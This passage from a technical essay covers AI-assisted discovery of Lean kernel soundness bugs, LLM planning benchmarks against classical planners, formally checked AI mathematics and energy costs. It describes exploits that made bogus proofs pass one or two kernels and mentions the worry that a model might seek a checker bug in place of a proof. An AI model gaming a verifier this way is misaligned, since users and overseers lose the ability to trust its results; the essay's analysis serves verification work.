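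|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | None on the recommended separate check |
| 28 July | 1 (the Collatz bug) | Ramana Kumar | An old version of a second kernel, nanoda, also accepted the proof |
| 10 August | 4 more, one of them only a possible soundness bug | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI specialised in cybersecurity | nanoda caught all four |
| 21 August | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda also accepted one of the bogus proofs |

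These bugs differed greatly in severity. The one fixed on 22 July could be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted (Lean, 2026). The Collatz bug was worse because, according to Lean (2026), it also worked against comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. One of the four bugs added to the list in August also affected comparator (Lean, 2026).

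The three later ones all needed deliberately constructed input (Lean, 2026). Someone who writes ordinary proofs in Lean would almost certainly never run into them, but they matter when a proof comes from a source that might try to deceive the checker.

AI systems now produce many proofs, and a model might look for a bug instead of a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) calls this worry theoretical so far. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

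The number of fixes also depends more on how well people search for bugs than on how reliable Lean is. Breitner recalls very few soundness bugs over many years, then a short spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. At least some of these bugs had probably been in the code for a long time. Other proof assistants had a similar spike. Each fix makes the kernel more reliable, but users now know that the kernel had several soundness bugs when it checked earlier proofs.

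Some people suggested restricting the programming features that let Kumar send a faulty definition straight to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because those features belong to the untrusted part of Lean, and an attacker could reach the kernel in other ways. The kernel itself therefore has to reject every bad definition.

### What a second kernel adds

The usual remedy is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. If two kernels each have a one in 1,000 chance of missing a bad proof, and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is one in a million. The programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Lean's kernels have done so too.

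The Collatz "disproof" passed both the official kernel and nanoda because each had a different bug. Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version with a separate bug that nanoda's developer had since fixed. The "disproof" was built so that the expression the official kernel ignored was one that the old nanoda accepted.

The calculation that assumes independent errors can't predict this failure, because an attacker who knows a bug in each kernel can use both in a single proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Either way, an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

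Kernels can also share a bug when one copies from another. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had carried over that part of the design. One of the bogus proofs that led to the August fixes also passed nanoda, according to Lean (2026), although the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, criticizes independent checking in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 30 July 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing a complete proof for others to check uses a lot of memory, and he argues that systems designed this way end up putting too much into the kernel, where a bug does the most damage.

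Paulson prefers a design from the 1970s, in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof. But outsiders then have no certificate to check with their own software. Isabelle follows this design and, as Paulson acknowledges, has also had soundness bugs.

The evidence changed within days, when de Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda had caught all the further bugs OpenAI had found by then. Used as a second kernel, nanoda would have caught six of the seven actual or possible soundness bugs that OpenAI reported across both August releases. But these exploits all came from people looking for weaknesses, so Paulson may still be right that no independent checker has caught a mistake in a proof written in good faith.

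Proving a kernel correct is a stronger remedy. Lean began shipping four additional kernels in October, and one command runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, as almost all mathematicians do. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, although bugs in that kernel were the reason for building con-leche. A bug in that kernel would matter here only if con-leche's proof happened to rely on it, and none of the bugs in the table is likely to affect a proof by accident.

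This extra safety doesn't make con-leche slower. It executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and can check Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds with eight threads. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

The largest proofs are still a problem because fewer people have the computing resources to recheck them. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines of Lean. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to check it, and succeeding only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. At least one project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledges that the current method of rechecking with external kernels doesn't work at that scale.

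Better kernels also improve only one factor in the product. All six kernel checks accepted Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture, and more kernel checks would have accepted it too.

### Below the kernel

A correct kernel still depends on the software and hardware that run it. In August, Lean's developers fixed a memory-tracking bug in its runtime, the support code behind every Lean program. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could use the bug to make the official kernel accept a contradiction. The developers also began to require a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for large-number arithmetic, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

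Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault outside the kernel. With help from GPT-5.6, the security company found that one of Lean's basic functions for cutting up text could malfunction. The company used this fault to make a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear with Lean's marks of approval. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

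Con-leche's correctness proof covers the checking algorithm but not the compiler or runtime, so it doesn't rule out faults of this kind. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and another tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler too, so running both versions is much safer than running con-leche alone.

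Processors can also miscalculate without reporting an error. An error during a solver's search may produce a wrong proof, which a checker on another machine will reject. An error while the checker is running will most likely cause a crash or the rejection of a good proof, because the checker would accept a bad proof only if the error hit the exact step that should have failed. Repeating the check on a different machine further reduces the small risk of accepting a bad proof, and does so more reliably than running a second kernel on the same faulty processor.

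### Bugs and learned errors

People can usually reproduce a bug in a conventional program and correct it for everyone. TBTL's five-line example failed every time and is now part of cvc5's tests, so the same mistake can't return unnoticed. Lean's developers added the exploit behind the Collatz "disproof" to a public collection of tests for Lean kernels.

A learned error is harder to remove than a bug in code. A model that mistranslates a question may translate it correctly when the user rephrases or repeats it, so one success doesn't show that the weakness is gone. An engineer can't fix it by editing a few lines, and retraining the model may change its behaviour on other questions. Changing the prompt isn't a dependable solution either. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts for their additions, and none made the models significantly more accurate.

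The contrast has exceptions. One of the Lean bugs from August made the kernel's answer depend on earlier questions, an inconsistency people expect from a language model. Memory faults may appear on one machine but not another. Engineers can also make a network give the same output for the same input every time by fixing its weights, its settings and the way the hardware does the arithmetic.

Reproducibility can also make a solver's errors harder to detect. A majority vote can remove many of a model's random errors, but before the fix, cvc5 would have given the same wrong answer to 2*x* + *y* = 4 every time, and every tool that relied on it would have made the same mistake. Only a different solver or a checkable proof could have revealed the error.

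## Models that search and external programs that check

Language models now find plans and mathematical proofs that were far beyond them two years ago, and conventional programs check the results.

### Plans and how to check them

A planning problem asks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the available actions, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. Another lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal.

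Blocksworld is the field's standard toy problem. In *Inspire or Predict?*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which blocks A, B and C lie on a table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. B has to go on C first, because it can't move once A is on top of it.

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements and ten blocks in about 59 million, so a planner needs good rules of thumb to avoid going through them all. A validator checks a plan that has already been found. The widely used validator VAL starts from the initial arrangement, confirms that the conditions for the first action hold, applies that action's changes and moves on to the next action. At the end, it compares the result with the goal. A plan with 1,000 actions takes about 1,000 such steps to check, however hard it was to find.

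### The verdict in 2024

Two years ago, planners clearly outperformed models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, within days of its release. The test used 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, then the same problems with the names disguised. The planner Fast Downward solved both sets.

| 600 small Blocksworld problems | o1-preview | Average time | Fast Downward | Average time |
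|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 97.8% | 40 seconds | 100% | 0.265 seconds |
| Disguised names | 52.8% | 83 seconds | 100% | 0.265 seconds |
| Random strings as names | 37.3% | 111 seconds | 100% | 0.265 seconds |

The model cost $42.12 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward ran on a personal computer for almost nothing. GPT-4o, a standard language model of the time, cost $0.65 per 100 problems but solved only about a third of those with ordinary names.

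o1-preview did much worse on larger problems, solving 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. It also did badly when no plan existed. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 problems to make their goals unreachable, and o1-preview recognised only 27 as impossible. It gave a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54 and an empty plan without explanation for the other 19.

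They suggested combining the model with a sound verifier, as Kambhampati had already proposed. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a follow-up paper by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), did this with the o1 models. The verifier guaranteed that the combined system's answers were correct and helped it solve more problems.

### 360 new problems

Most of that verdict no longer holds for newer models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised May 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These problems are far larger than the 2024 problems. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks (up to 477) and need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

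Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools. VAL checked every plan, and an invalid plan counted as a failure. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. They included DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA, an older planner and a common baseline.

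| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names obscured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 31 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint patterns on a floor | 10 | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
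| Rovers: collect and transmit data on a planet | 34 | 28 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 32 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, 11 more than the best planner, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as the planner LAMA, while OpenAI's earlier models GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 solved 20 and none. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

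The overall lead depends heavily on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Picking the best of the three planners in each domain would solve 253 problems, more than Gemini's total. The models do best where the same few actions repeat, as in Childsnack and Spanner, while the planners are far ahead on Rovers. The best model seems to have caught up with the planners on this test, but an 11-problem lead is too small to show that it is better at planning in general.

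Corrêa and colleagues tested whether the models relied on familiar words by replacing every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner. The number of tasks solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, but GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93.

In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the domains anyway from the structure of the rules. For example, it identified Sokoban as a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid. Some of its success in those domains may therefore come from similar problems in its training data. But its score fell by seven problems across those four domains and by seven across the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't explain much of the result.

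Some valid plans are also impressively long. GPT-5 found one for the elevator domain with 1,729 steps. If each step had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fatal error, a plan that long would have only about an 18% chance of being valid.

DeepSeek-R1 needs much more hardware than the three planners, though it solved fewer problems than any of them. It needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, over 100 times the memory that each planner was allowed. The planners ran on one processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds.

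### Where each side does better

The planners fail almost completely on some problems. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose complex problems to strain them, 48 from Blocksworld and 48 from Grippers, in which robots carry objects between rooms. GPT-5.2 solved all 96, taking about 102 seconds on average.

| Solved within 300 seconds | GPT-5.2 | OPTIC | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
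| Blocksworld | 48 of 48 | 22 of 48 | 13 of 48 |
| Grippers | 48 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 7 of 48 |

This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 can solve problems that these planners can't solve in five minutes. But the selection favoured the model, so the problems aren't a fair sample of planning problems. The planners also had a sixth of the time that Corrêa and colleagues allowed, and Fast Downward has many search settings that can give very different results.

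A system could try Fast Downward for a few seconds and call the model only if it fails, because the planner apparently found a Blocksworld plan almost at once or not at all. It solved 13 of 48 problems, and Fan and colleagues report an average time of 218.4 seconds. If it had solved those 13 instantly and run to the time limit on the other 35, the average would have been 218.75 seconds.

In the results from Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu between them solved at least 279 of the 360 problems, which is the sum of the better score in each domain. A system that tried Scorpion Maidu first would need the model only for the 126 problems that Scorpion Maidu left unsolved, and validating the model's plans would take very little extra computing.

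Yu and colleagues combine a language model and a planner more closely. Their system divides a large problem into smaller ones and gives these to the planner Fast Downward. When the planner runs out of time, a language model suggests an intermediate situation to aim for, such as a partly built tower. The planner still has to find the actions that lead there, so a poor suggestion can waste time or lead to a longer plan, but it can't put an impossible action in the plan. In their experiments, having the model suggest intermediate situations worked better than having it choose the next action.

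Whether an external planner helps also depends on the model. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested models alone and in a system that translates a plain-language description into PDDL, repairs the translation and sends it to a planner. The table shows the success rates on four sets from PlanBench, the collection of planning tests that Valmeekam and colleagues also used.

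| PlanBench set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no real difference to Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.4's scores without a planner are surprisingly low for a successor to GPT-5, so the settings or the grading may explain part of that improvement.

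On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, using the planner lowered the Gemini models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 76% to 68%. GPT-5 improved from 34% to 40%. The planner received only the model's translation of each puzzle, so the most likely explanation is that the Gemini models solved these puzzles more reliably than they translated them.

La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the answers, which makes small differences hard to interpret. When it graded the same answers three times, the success rate on one task varied by 12 percentage points. Variation of that size could explain the drop from 76% to 68%, but the drop from 78% to 20% is much too large. A conventional validator would have given the same grades every time, at least for answers in a fixed format.

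### No plan or a wrong plan

Counting solved problems treats all failures alike, but planners and models fail differently. A planner usually fails by running out of time or memory, so the user knows it has found no plan. A model may return a plan that looks complete but contains an impossible action. The figures from Corrêa and colleagues look quite different when these two kinds of failure are counted separately.

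| Result on 360 problems | Valid plan | Invalid plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, if it has no bugs | 234 | 0 | 126 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without a validator | 245 | up to 115 | the rest |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with VAL | 245 | 0 | 115 |

Suppose a valid plan is worth one unit to a delivery company, having no plan is worth zero, and acting on an invalid plan costs *c* units. If all 115 of Gemini's failures were invalid plans, using the model without a validator would be worth 245 − 115*c*, compared with 234 for the planner. The planner would be better if *c* is more than about 0.1, and sending trucks out on a plan that fails halfway surely costs more than a tenth of what a good plan earns. With VAL rejecting the invalid plans, the model would be worth 245 whatever *c* is, which is more than the planner, before counting the cost of running the model.

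Fan and colleagues sorted failures by type, though for much smaller models they had trained themselves. Their version of Llama-8B produced valid plans for 78% of the Blocksworld test problems. On 16% of the problems, its plan contained an action whose conditions didn't hold, on 2% it broke a safety rule, and on 4% it never reached the goal. All the plans were in the correct format, so none of these failures would have been obvious at a glance.

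Conventional programs also helped train the models. The planner OPTIC generated the example plans, and VAL confirmed that they were valid. VAL then graded the models' own attempts, giving the lowest scores to plans in the wrong format and the next lowest to plans that broke a safety rule. External programs can therefore improve a model's planning even if the finished model never calls them.

When the system checked the plans from the trained version of Qwen3-14B and let it try again after an invalid one, the success rate rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. The same model without that training reached only 25%, even with an average of 4.13 attempts.

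A sound planner can also produce a dangerous plan if its input omits a relevant safety rule. In one simulation by Fan and colleagues, a classical planner stacked blocks in an order that would have made them collide. It used an older version of PDDL that has no notation for safety rules, so its input most likely omitted the rule. A physical robot arm had a collision when it followed a similar sequence, while the trained model's plan avoided it. VAL would also have accepted the unsafe plan if its input had omitted the rule.

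### Proving that a plan is the shortest

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan in their test, however long. Classical planners keep a clear advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and D is on the table. The goal is to put D on A and leave the rest of the tower alone, which takes one move. In its reasoning, Gemini often used a simpler strategy for Blocksworld: put every block on the table, then build the goal from scratch. Here this takes five moves, two to take the tower apart and three to build the new one, but VAL would accept this plan as well as the one-move plan.

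VAL can count the moves in a plan, but it can't confirm that no shorter plan exists. An optimal planner typically does this by calculating a lower bound on the number of moves still needed from each situation it reaches. Once it has a plan of 40 moves and every remaining option would take at least 40 in total, it can stop, because no shorter plan is possible. A language model may find the same plan, but the user can't tell from its answer that the plan is the shortest. Corrêa and colleagues know of no purely generative method that guarantees the shortest plan.

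The same problem arises when no plan can reach the goal. VAL would have rejected the 54 impossible plans that o1-preview wrote in 2024, but the rejections wouldn't have shown that the goals were unreachable.

### Ten theorems with certificates

A proof assistant can verify a mathematical claim about infinitely many cases by checking a complete formal proof of it. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an unreleased model, each with a Lean proof. Each result solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one.

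One of the ten is about connecting every pair of points in a set with a line in one of *k* colours. With two colours, six points always produce a triangle whose sides are all the same colour, but five points may not. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed to guarantee such a triangle grows faster than exponentially as the number of colours increases.

A SAT solver can easily settle the case of six points and two colours. There are 15 lines, so it needs 15 true-or-false variables and has only 32,768 colourings to rule out. But the new theorem covers every number of colours, and no finite list of such cases could prove it. The result therefore shows that a model can find arguments for problems that SAT solvers can't take as input, not that it outperforms a SAT solver on problems the solver can handle.

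According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, OpenAI says its system generated the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Lean's tactics may have filled in routine steps, so external solving may have played a modest part, but none of the ideas came from the kernel.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), from the technology company noze, describes a release with 249 pages of mathematics but only twelve main formal statements. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel still has to compare those twelve statements, and the definitions they use, with the claims in the papers. The main proof files contain no unfinished steps and assume only Lean's three standard axioms. At the time of release, AI agents had reviewed the formal versions, and human peer review hadn't begun.

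In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent that proof privately to mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper. Experts who read a proof can judge whether its ideas are new or useful elsewhere, which a kernel can't do. But ten such reviews would take a lot of expert time, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can recheck the Lean proofs. They can also use kernels that have received bug fixes since August.

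The cost of finding the proofs is less clear. Citing press reports, noze gives about $2,000 for all ten, while Willison (2026), a software developer, understood OpenAI to mean less than $2,000 for each. The total was therefore between about $2,000 and $20,000 at the company's usual prices, not counting training the model or paying the people involved. Willison also points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success, so we can't work out a success rate from the ten results.

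### One sign error in 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems lets readers see what happens when only some of the proofs are formal. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive kind of reasoning for subscribers. This time, OpenAI also published figures on how many problems it had tried.

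*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the repository's warning about the manuscripts that came without Lean code: "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena reports that none of the three had Lean code.

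A kernel catches mistakes such as sign errors. Someone expanding −(*a* − *b*) might write −*a* − *b* instead of −*a* + *b*, and a human reader can easily miss this in a long calculation. Lean would reject the step, because the two expressions are equal only when *b* is 0. If OpenAI had tried to formalise the whole argument, it would very probably have found the mistake before publication.

The three failures are only weak evidence that the formal manuscripts were more reliable. All three were in manuscripts without Lean code, but they came from one original error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so that error had about a 55% chance of turning up in one of them even if formalisation made no difference.

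The two groups also differed in other ways. OpenAI didn't choose at random which proofs to formalise, and some subjects are much harder to formalise than others. One withdrawn manuscript was about Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry, where just stating a theorem in Lean can take thousands of lines of definitions. Readers may also have looked more closely at the famous problems than at the rest, so errors in the rest may be undercounted.

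A paper can come with Lean code even though its main theorem hasn't been checked. Xena counted about 38 such cases. theHigherGeometer (2026), who quoted that count on the social network Mastodon, believes that a document on the homotopy hypothesis, a question in topology, has the same problem. For a paper like that, Lean's kernel would accept all the code even if the main proof contained a sign error.

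To measure how many mistakes formalisation removes, researchers could take a few hundred finished manuscripts, formalise a random half, and have experts look for errors in all of them without knowing which had been formalised. Measuring the value of an external solver would take a different experiment, in which a model and a conventional prover worked on the same formal problems with the same budget. OpenAI's releases show that a model can find the proofs and a separate program can check them. They include neither experiment, so they don't show how many errors the check prevented or whether a solver would have helped with the search.

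The planning studies come closer to a controlled comparison because the models and planners worked on the same problems, and Corrêa and colleagues judged the models' plans by a fixed standard. But the two sides had very different computing resources, so the results compare whole systems as people would use them rather than models and planners with equal resources.

### A missing case in a human proof

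External checking is also useful when people wrote the original proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that its proof was complete, but the manuscript for one part, the quasithin case, was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages.

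The project exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Experts easily overlook small errors because they usually see what the author meant and read on. In a formal proof every step has to follow, so the agents had to repair or replace any that didn't.

Axiom Math's Lean version of the classification, which Xena discusses, can't leave out a case in this way if its definitions are right. The theorem was already known, so formally proving it provides little evidence about whether models can discover new mathematics.

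## Energy and money

In the planning tests, the best models solved about as many problems as the planners but needed far more hardware. The extra cost of using a model for a computation depends on how many tokens the model writes and the cost per token.

Energy is the simplest cost to compare, because it doesn't depend on what companies decide to charge. Its unit is the joule, and a device that draws one watt uses one joule per second. If a model solves a problem without a solver, the energy is

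*T* × *e*,

where *T* is the number of tokens it writes and *e* is the energy per token. If the model formalises the problem and calls an external solver, the energy is

*F* × *e* + *P* × *t*,

where *F* is the number of tokens the formalisation takes, *P* is the power of the processor in watts and *t* is the solving time in seconds. The same formulas give the cost in money if *e* is the price of a token and *P* the price of a second of processor time.

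### Why a token costs so much

A language model has to use all its weights to produce one token, or a large share of them if it activates only some at a time. Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. For every token, the graphics processors (GPUs) have to fetch all 54 gigabytes from memory and do about 54 billion multiplications and additions. They have to repeat this work for the next token because it depends on the last one.

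Fetching the weights from memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one arithmetic operation and 350 to 480 picojoules for one access to GDDR6, a common kind of graphics memory. If each access fetches four weights, reading all 27 billion weights takes roughly 2.4 to 3.2 joules, while the arithmetic takes about 0.07 joules.

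*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured an even higher figure of 29.8 joules per token for this model on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The server generated about 48 tokens per second and drew about 1,400 watts throughout. The GPUs used 59% of that power, and the rest went to the CPUs, fans, power supplies and other parts.

A processor instruction that adds two numbers uses a tiny fraction of the energy a language model uses per token. If a processor core draws 10 watts and executes a billion simple instructions per second, which is a cautious assumption, each instruction takes ten billionths of a joule. One token therefore uses as much energy as about three billion instructions.

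This also matters for Percepta's plan to put an interpreter inside a language model. Percepta's transformer uses little energy per token because it has very few weights. But if every token had to pass through 27 billion weights, a program of a million instructions would take at least a million tokens and about 30 million joules, compared with a hundredth of a joule on the processor. To avoid this, engineers would have to let the interpreter run without the rest of the network.

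### Sharing the weights among users

The figure of 29.8 joules applies to a server that handles one request at a time. Commercial services batch requests, which means they process many together. The GPUs fetch each weight once for the whole batch, so the requests share the energy of fetching it.

Luo and colleagues also tested their server with ordinary chat conversations. At one new request per second, it used 2.96 joules per token. At 16 requests per second, it used 0.92 joules per token, because it generated almost four times as many tokens per second while the GPUs' power rose only from 662 to 802 watts.

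Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared running models one request at a time with running them in full batches on the same mathematics and coding problems. They used a server with eight GPUs and counted only the GPUs' energy. Running one request at a time used between 9.8 and 33 joules per token, depending on the model, which was on average 6.6 times as much as running full batches.

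*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) criticises energy measurements of single requests as unrepresentative because such requests leave the GPUs underused. That criticism is fair for a large commercial service, but a single request is still the realistic case for someone who runs a model on their own machine.

Batching helps less with long outputs because each request needs its own record of the text so far, and as these records grow, fewer fit in memory at once. In Yang and Armour's longest runs, the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first 8,000. Long written reasoning therefore uses more energy per token than a short formalisation, so a formula with a constant *e* somewhat understates what a solver saves.

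The formulas also leave out the energy of reading the prompt, which can matter when a formalisation depends on pages of rules. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) treats this energy as a fixed amount used before the model starts writing tokens. In one test, a small Llama model processed 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each in a single batch. The batch took 1.19 kilojoules when each answer had 10 tokens and 5.93 kilojoules when each had 512. Each additional token per answer therefore took about 9.4 joules for the whole batch, and the fixed part was about 1,100 joules, as much as writing about 116 tokens per answer.

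Language models use far less energy to read a token than to write one, but reading still uses some. A long prompt also increases the energy needed to write each token, by between 1.3% and 51.8% in the ten models that Solovyeva and Castor tested in *Towards Green AI* (2026).

### One problem, with and without a solver

Luo and colleagues tested their model on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. With written reasoning switched on, the model averaged 10,506 tokens and 313 kilojoules per problem, enough energy to run a 10-watt lamp for almost nine hours. The server handled one problem at a time.

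Suppose that an external solver could settle such a problem in 10 seconds on a processor that draws 10 watts, and that the model first needs 500 tokens to write the formalisation. These figures are illustrative. The solver would use 100 joules, and the formalisation would use about 15 kilojoules at the same 29.8 joules per token. The energy saving would be 21-fold, compared with 3,000-fold if only the solver's energy were counted. The formalisation would account for 99% of the energy still used.

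Ten watts may be an overestimate of a solver's power draw. *Accelerating Hybrid XOR-CNF Boolean Satisfiability Problems Natively with In-Memory Computing* (2025) reports 1.5 watts for a SAT solver on a server processor. Using the lower figure would hardly change the total, because the solver accounts for so little of it.

Waiting for the solver could matter more. When Luo and colleagues ran the model as a coding agent, the GPUs still drew about 150 watts while other programs ran, and the processors drew more than 300. The whole server probably drew around 770 watts during these pauses. If no one else can use the server in the meantime, ten seconds of waiting takes 7.7 kilojoules.

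| Conditions | Model alone | Model and solver | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 313 kJ | 15.0 kJ | 21-fold |
| The whole server waits for the solver | 313 kJ | 22.6 kJ | 14-fold |
| Batched requests, at 0.92 joules per token | 9.7 kJ | 0.56 kJ | 17-fold |
| One request at a time, formalisation takes 5,000 tokens | 313 kJ | 149 kJ | 2-fold |
| One request at a time, solver runs for 10 hours | 313 kJ | 375 kJ | none |

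Batching makes both methods much cheaper but hardly changes the ratio between them. The saving can never exceed a factor of *T*/*F*, which is 21 here, even if the solver uses no energy. Shortening the formalisation is therefore a better first step towards efficiency than looking for a faster solver.

The example favours the solver by assuming that a model can write a 500-token formalisation straight away. Many competition problems have no such formalisation, because working out how to state the problem is most of the work.

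The choice of model can matter more than the choice between a model and a solver. Among the systems that got at least 80% of AIME problems right in Yang and Armour's tests, energy per correct answer ranged from 5.4 to 180 kilojoules, a 33-fold difference.

### When a solver costs more

Setting the two formulas against each other shows that a solver saves energy only if

*P* × *t* < (*T* − *F*) × *e*.

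The right-hand side is the energy saved by writing fewer tokens. If the formalisation is as long as the solution would have been, the model saves no tokens, so even a solver that uses no energy can't reduce the total. This is probably the case for the workshop schedule.

Long formalisations have the same effect on harder problems. A model may reason for thousands of tokens about how to state a problem, send it to the solver, get an error message and try again. All those tokens count towards *F*. In the AIME example, the advantage disappears once the formalisation takes about 10,500 tokens.

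A solver can also search for so long that it uses more energy than the model saves by not solving the problem in writing. With the figures above, that would take 8.3 hours. With batched requests, it would take only 15 minutes, because the model uses less energy per token.

Solvers can reach their practical limits suddenly. If every additional yes-or-no choice doubles the solving time, a problem that takes 10 seconds will take more than 11 hours with just 12 more choices. If the solver never finishes, the user pays for the failed search and gets no answer.

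A time limit keeps that loss small. Corrêa and colleagues stopped their planners after 30 minutes. At 10 watts, a failed 30-minute attempt uses 18 kilojoules, the same as a language model generating about 600 tokens when it handles one request at a time, or 20,000 tokens when it handles requests in large batches. In the same tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. If each token used 0.92 joules, an attempt that reached the limit would use 60 kilojoules.

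### Writing the program once

A model doesn't have to formalise every problem separately. It can write a program for a whole family of problems, and people can then run that program as often as they like. If writing it takes *W* tokens and people use it *n* times, each use costs

*W* × *e* / *n* + *P* × *t*.

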